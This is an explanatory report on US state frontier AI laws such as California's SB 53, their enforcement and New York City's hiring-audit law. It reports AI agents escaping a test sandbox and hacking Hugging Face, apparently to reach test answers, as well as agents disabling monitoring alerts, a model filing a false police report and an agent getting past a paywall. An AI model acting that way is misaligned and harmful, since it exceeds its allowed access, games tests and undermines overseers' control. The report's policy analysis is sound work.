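# State AI Laws as a Response to AI Risk: Enforcement, Whistleblower Statutes and Labour Law

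## What do state AI laws require, and who can enforce them?

Many US state laws on artificial intelligence regulate a single use of the technology, such as chatbots for children or software that helps employers discipline staff. California, New York and Illinois have each also passed a frontier AI law, which applies to developers of the most capable models and addresses the risk of mass casualties or damage above a billion dollars. Those developers are also employers, so much older state laws on dismissal and whistleblowing apply to them too. The two groups of laws overlap in practice because the people best placed to know whether a developer has broken a frontier AI law usually work for it.

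### Why the states legislated first

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited "inaction by Congress" as the background to the state's own legislation, and counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian. President Trump has preferred to leave oversight to the industry. In late September 2026 executives of the top AI companies met him in Washington to endorse self-regulation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed that state's law, as the National Law Review noted. (Whether federal law can displace the state rules, which lawyers call preemption, is a separate question.)

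California's first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The bill would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models, and it would have clarified their liability for harm. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought the bill might limit innovation, as Jeanne Kuang of CalMatters reports in the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

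Newsom had meanwhile convened a group of AI researchers, who reported in June 2025. The following month Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to carry out some of their recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires disclosure, but no outside audits or kill switch. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. John Bailey is more favourable, arguing in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

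Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected, in a memorandum issued the same day, that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, with a bill that the Daily Herald described as mirroring the other two. The legislature sent it to the governor on 26 June 2026. The same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes together as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate the same models in those states and everywhere else.

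### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

SB 53 sorts companies by computing power and then by revenue. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

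The act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
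- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some harms regardless of their size. It doesn't cover harm from information that was already publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, or harm from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, because the casualties or losses must come from a single incident.

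### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

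SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards rather than setting a minimum level of safety for models. The state can then penalise a developer for departing from its written framework, which gives legal force to promises the larger companies were already making voluntarily. However, a breach is harder to prove when the framework is vague.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. "Deploy"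 means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's own staff needs no transparency report.

Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

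1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

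A hack in late July 2026 showed how much this wording leaves out. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the hack, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that California law did not require the disclosure. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, which is consistent with the law's definitions. A hack that injures nobody cannot be an incident of the first or third kind, and one that does far less than a billion dollars of damage will not be of the second. The fourth kind requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its own developer, and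 breaking into another company's systems does not by itself meet that condition.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. In September, California's governor ordered agencies to advise on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large frontier developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This partly fills the gap left by the definition of "deploy", but only officials see the summaries, because California's public records law does not apply to them or to incident reports. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that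 risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is not a breach if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them, so SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they fail to.

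### How New York and Illinois differ

The other two statutes repeat most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of incident. The table below compares the three laws, using the rewritten text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As of December 2026, only California's is in force.

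| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (revenue over $500 million) | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| Duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, quarterly risk summaries, no false statements | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file with the state | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
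| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office handles breaches of the filing rule | Attorney General; the state emergency agency handles breaches of the filing rule |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks | None | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks |

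New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers fund the office, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some duties without a new statute. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

Illinois's audit requirement is the largest addition to the Californian model. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, give it access to unredacted material and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the auditor checks whether the company followed the required processes, and that no provision requires an assessment of whether the models are safe.

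### Three routes of enforcement

A legal duty has practical force only if somebody can act on a breach. There are three routes for laws of this kind: a public authority takes action, a private person sues, or an insider makes a report that leads to one of those.

All three frontier AI laws rely mainly on the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, who alone can sue for the main civil penalties. If that office lacks the staff, evidence or will to bring a case, nobody else can recover them. A lack of evidence is the most likely problem. SB 53 itself gives no official the right to enter a laboratory or test a model, so the state depends heavily on what developers publish and report. The developer also makes the first decision about whether an event meets the definition of an incident.

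The second route, a lawsuit by an individual, is mostly unavailable. A private right of action lets individuals, not only public bodies, sue over a breach of a statute. New York and Illinois both state that their laws create none, and California lets only its Attorney General seek the civil penalty under its law. California's SB 1119, a 2026 law on companion chatbots, does allow a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue. WilmerHale found no such right in any of the state's other AI and privacy bills of that session. Victims of an AI disaster could still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence, because all three frontier AI laws leave existing remedies in place, but those claims normally come after the harm.

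An employee may know that a published risk assessment omitted a bad result, or that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. An outsider could not tell this from the documents. Reporting it to the Attorney General can lead to a public case, and the employee's evidence can also support a private claim.

Speaking up is risky because employment in California, New York and Illinois is at-will by default. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, without notice and for almost any reason or none. Whistleblower statutes make an exception by forbidding retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming an employee because of a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the statute covers both its content and its recipient. A company may therefore dismiss a safety researcher because it has cancelled a project, but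 not because the researcher made a protected disclosure to the Attorney General. Much of the litigation in this field is about the employer's actual reason for acting. SB 53 added protections for some employees, alongside the general whistleblower statutes that cover workers in every industry.

### What "effective" means

A state law can reduce AI risk by detecting dangerous conduct, deterring it, or giving someone the power to stop it. In this report, a law is effective to the extent that it does at least one of these. The number of companies that publish the required documents is a poor measure of effectiveness, since a company can comply with every disclosure rule and still build something dangerous.

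Detection means that someone outside the company learns of a danger early enough to act. Deterrence depends on how much a company expects to lose by breaking the law. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Penalties for several violations can add up, and a public lawsuit by the state would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, but the fines alone are unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model.

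None of the three laws expressly empowers an official to order a dangerous model shut down. New York and Illinois do forbid a large frontier developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of any unpaid fees. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended a power to order shutdowns, along with safety standards set by the state instead of by each company, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those recommendations are not yet law.

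## Have attorneys general enforced the laws on frontier developers?

California's SB 53 is the only state frontier AI law in force. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a penalty under it in its first eleven months. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but under much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Attorneys general elsewhere have also pursued OpenAI, mostly under consumer protection law.

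### The hack and what OpenAI disclosed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find the test answers there, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. About 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's court filing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

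Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The state alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. OpenAI made its own part public on 21 July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. More came out over the following months:

- On 26 August OpenAI published a report acknowledging that its experimental models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.
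- On 30 September it said that it had sent notices to 100 third parties. These went to organisations whose security controls the models had bypassed, or whose websites or services they had harmed or may have disrupted, as Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports.
- By mid-November, according to the state, OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had made 27 of them public.

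The notices and the incidents are not directly comparable, because one incident can affect several organisations.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

Other states acted before California did. On 3 August 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI. They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it was able to run them safely. They also asked it to ensure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). (About two months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whose case a later section examines.)

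Alabama, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

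Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. He said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. In 2025 he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The state can try to enforce such an agreement separately from any statute, but only against the company that signed it.

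Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it the next day (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Also on 30 September, Bonta told a conference that he was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

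The lawsuit followed on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court, against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. On the first, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, while continuing to test them despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. On the second, he argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state is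 also concerned about power grids, hospitals and banks.

The claim about misleading statements is probably easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's statements with its internal records. In the nuisance claim, the state is asking a court to treat the risk from a company's private experiments as an injury to the public, even though the best-documented attack hit a single company and did limited damage. Bonta responds that the attack was not isolated, and his complaint describes unauthorised access to other targets, including a foreign government's database of health information.

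OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. If other developers have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, but it does not help much against the allegation that the company misdescribed them.

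The state is seeking restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the practices. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who received a misleading statement, the total would be far larger. Either way, an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to safety than the penalty. The case has barely begun, and the state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

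It is one of many state cases against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, in what its attorney general's office called the first such suit by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At least eight states had sued by November. Those cases concern harm to children and other users of ChatGPT, which the frontier AI laws do not cover.

### Could the state have used SB 53?

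As the previous section explained, the hack probably was not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law excludes a model's deception of its developer only during a test designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstates this exclusion when it says it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The more serious obstacle to calling the hack a critical safety incident is that the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

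A later event comes closer to meeting the definition. According to the passages of the complaint that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. As far as the description shows, this did not happen in a test of deception. If the agents used deception and the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether the company filed one.

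SB 53 also imposes duties other than reporting. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies are part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the same facts could support a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the amount available under the Unfair Competition Law. However, the complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

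Attorneys general have good legal reasons to prefer the older laws. A false statement breaches SB 53 only if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and the developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about ordinary cybersecurity. It lets a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. Because the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" practice, the state can also use a breach of another statute, potentially including SB 53, as part of the same claim.

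So California can subpoena a developer and sue it under general law even if the developer has broken no duty in the state's frontier AI law. The main limitation is that this kind of enforcement comes late. Bonta sued over the hack four months after it happened, and it was the victim who discovered it. Through the subpoena, the state learned of more than 80 incidents, about three times as many as the public knew of, but Bonta says that OpenAI otherwise supplied little beyond public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this part of the suit as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the investigation.

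### Complaints from outside groups

The best-known accusation of a breach of SB 53 itself came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also operate independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because companies write their own frameworks, they can also dispute what the rules mean, and a court may find it hard to penalise a breach of an unclear promise. The accusation does not appear to have led to a penalty.

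A second group of critics, made up of four advocacy organisations, went directly to court on 12 November, four days before Bonta sued. They filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples go beyond OpenAI and include an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and an AI agent that got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from Georgia. The organisations want the court to halt development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

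This suit uses one of the few routes open to private parties. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs seek a court order if they have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The four groups must show such a loss before a judge considers their broader argument. A freeze on development at five companies is also a much larger remedy than the changes to testing and monitoring that would address the incidents they describe.

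### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 rests on a theory of regulation that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out in detail. The paper describes what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written today may be useless or harmful in two years, and rules are hard to remove once they are in force. But if lawmakers wait until they know more, the public may go unprotected against serious harm. The paper proposes starting with a law that produces evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and requires them to disclose it. Public bodies then check what the companies say, and legislators use the results to write better laws.

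This argument depends on whether the state can verify what companies disclose. If it can't, mandatory disclosure mostly produces documents that companies can word as they like. The legislature removed some of the means of verification before SB 53 passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the changes made in response to opposition included dropping the independent audits that were to begin in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to make certain adjustments by regulation. The earlier version had delayed the audits until 2030 because, according to another Assembly analysis, the AI auditing industry was still too young to meet the demand.

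Without audits, verification falls mainly to two public offices. The Office of Emergency Services must sort incident reports by urgency and judge whether a company's summary of its risk assessments is believable. That takes staff who can read model evaluation results and notice what is missing, an unusual skill for a disaster agency. The Attorney General's staff need similar knowledge to decide which internal records to demand. After SB 53 passed, Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

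The state will have to compete with the companies for the small number of such people. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. His co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI.

The events of 2026 give the theory some support. Nobody in 2025 could have listed the ways agents would escape from tests, and a detailed rulebook written then might well have missed the problem. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong, that it was a bill the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. However, the public learned about the hack, the most important evidence of the year, because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it, not through SB 53. When KQED reported on the incident in July, only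 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The other developers may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or decided not to mention them, and SB 53 gives the state little means of telling which.

The state also has reason to doubt how far it can trust the companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as their models approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 allows such changes to a framework if the developer publishes and explains them.

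Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. They recommend that the state strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all AI research and each generation of models builds the next.

### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December, less than a month after that report, California legislators introduced several bills that go further. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports the two main ones, analyses them in *RTFB* (2026).

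The first, AB 1, is by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, with the Assembly's Speaker as co-author. It would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Its main change would be to place "embedded evaluators" inside frontier developers. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as independent safety auditors. The bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Other sections deal with penalties and emergency shutdowns.

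SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, aims to slow development. It would limit the share of computing power a developer may devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and require a delay before a company uses a new model for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance, and the government would adjust those limits over time. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, and a fourth, SB 13, appears to build on AB 1.

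The hack is a good argument for embedded evaluators. An evaluator inside the company could see a failed test or a disabled monitor without waiting for the developer to decide whether it counts as an incident. Embedding evaluators goes further than the yearly audit in Illinois's law. Bonta's department is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, which suggests that Bonta, who is in charge of enforcing SB 53, considers his present powers inadequate. Supporters also say that the state cannot wait for Congress. A comprehensive federal bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

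Some objections to AB 1 are practical. In 2025 the legislature expected a shortage of qualified auditors until 2030, and AB 1 would need people with even rarer skills to work inside the companies. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, so their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them. Mowshowitz endorses AB 1 on the expectation that its authors will fix technical problems in the draft.

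A more political objection is that heavy regulation protects the largest developers, because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, so the bills would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a fair answer for SB 27 but a less complete one for AB 1, whose lower threshold could bring more companies under at least some of the rules.

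SB 27 is the more controversial bill. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon approves of AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27, because it limits the share of computing power that a company can use for AI research. A company could do more research without exceeding that share by buying more computing power for other purposes. The evidence dilemma is also more serious for SB 27, because a badly chosen limit on research could do lasting damage before anyone knew it was wrong. Mowshowitz concedes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

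Several other researchers at the companies have welcomed the bills, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They spoke for themselves, and their employers may disagree. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any that pass.

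## What does the enforcement of AI rules in hiring, health care and insurance show?

Some states and cities regulated AI in particular fields before any state passed a frontier AI law, so these sectoral laws have a longer enforcement record. Most of them bind deployers, which are organisations that use AI systems built by others, such as employers, hospitals and insurers. The best-studied example is New York City's law on hiring software. Like SB 53, it requires companies to publish documents about their own systems and leaves much of the interpretation of the rules to them.

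### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. The law took effect in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it is using the tool.

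The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a very low ratio, keep using the tool and still comply, although a rejected applicant might then use the figure in an ordinary discrimination suit.

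That possibility gives employers a reason not to publish. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination suit can cost much more.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers behaved in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The rates were similar among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

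The 95% may include employers that did not break the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it and decided that the law did not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one needs an audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is outside its scope, a result the study terms "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

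Some evidence also suggests that employers withheld bad results. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits came from only 31 organisations and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Many of the audits were poor evidence for or against bias. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the researchers calculated that in the worst case the missing data could have pushed 70% of the ratios below 0.8. A few auditors had tested tools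 on invented data, in some cases with scores from a random number generator.

### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge, relied mainly on complaints. It received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

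One reason was that complaints were misdirected. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline advised one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would not have solved the whole problem, because rejected applicants rarely know which software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave to the score.

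The department also missed problems in the documents it did read. It reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Because it reviewed only companies that had published audits, it could not find employers that should have published one and did not.

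Wright and colleagues attributed the passive enforcement partly to the law, which they said gave the department no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, report that the Comptroller found the department could do so but rarely did. The Comptroller's view seems more convincing, at least for the duty to post audits, because an official needs no special power to look at a company's public website.

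The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and more technical help. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches on its own initiative, or to investigate all of the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a system that depends on complaints was unlikely to produce any.

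The city has since become more aggressive. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has said he will use existing laws against technology companies. The mayor has also proposed the POWER Act, which would let New Yorkers themselves sue over unfair business practices, though Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* describes its prospects as uncertain. The tougher approach does not appear to have produced a penalty under Local Law 144 so far.

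SB 53 avoids part of this problem because computing power and revenue are harder to reinterpret than the weight an employer gives to a score. However, a lack of incident reports is as ambiguous as a lack of bias audits. New York City's experience is also a warning for Illinois's planned audits of large frontier developers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies file audits with the enforcing agency in a standard format and the agency keep them in a public archive. Even then, the agency would need staff who can recognise a bad audit.

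### Employment decisions in Illinois and California

Illinois forbids discriminatory results instead of requiring audits. Since 1 January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these purposes. Someone who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later go to court. Publishing a biased tool's impact ratio therefore does not make the tool lawful, but applicants still need some reason to suspect it. An earlier Illinois law, on AI analysis of video interviews, has required notice and consent since 2020 but specifies no penalty.

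California regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions (CDF Labor Law, 2026). They also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This makes it easier for a worker to prove a claim, because the employer should still have the evidence when a lawsuit begins.

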